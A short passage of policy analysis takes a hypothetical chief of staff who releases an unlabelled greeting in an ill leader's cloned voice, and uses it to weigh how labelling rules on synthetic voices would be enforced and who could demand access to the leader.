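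Suppose Velmark adopted the EU's rules and Denmark's proposal together. If Korvin's chief of staff released an unlabelled greeting in her cloned voice while she was in the clinic, he would break both. But the regulator would need evidence that the voice was synthetic, and the chief of staff would control most of that evidence. Korvin would be the person entitled to complain about the use of her voice, but she might be too ill to do so. A relative, a court or parliament would need the power to demand access to her.
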